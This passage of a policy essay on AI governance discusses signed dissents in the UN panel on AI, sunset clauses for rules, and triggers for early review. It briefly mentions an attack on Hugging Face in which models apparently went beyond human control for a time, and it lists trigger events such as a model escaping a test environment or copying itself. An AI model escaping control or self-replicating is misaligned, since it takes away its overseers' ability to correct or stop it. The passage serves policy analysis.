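The chapter on jobs does much better. It explains that economists disagree about how far AI will reduce employment partly because they make different assumptions about whether it will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Readers can then watch for evidence about that assumption. In a signed dissent, a member could do the same in a paragraph by identifying the sentence they reject, explaining why, and saying what would change their mind. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that the UN panel publish notes of dissent. It also suggests letting an advisory council amend the panel's wording by a two-thirds vote, which makes such notes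 more important because a vote can change a sentence even if the evidence hasn't changed.

Every decision also needs a review date. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench rules that don't work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed. A rule that lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it reduces the risk of entrenchment, although companies may wait for it to expire. The UN panel's yearly reports will give governments a regular occasion to reconsider their decisions.

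But a year is a long time in this field. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, and the attack on Hugging Face came five months later. The attack doesn't prove them wrong, because the models didn't stay beyond human control. But an agency relying on their judgment should have reviewed it that week. It can prepare by naming in advance the events that will trigger an early review, such as an escape from a test environment or an evaluator's finding that a model can copy itself. The list should also include events that would justify relaxing the rule, or the reviews will only make it stricter.
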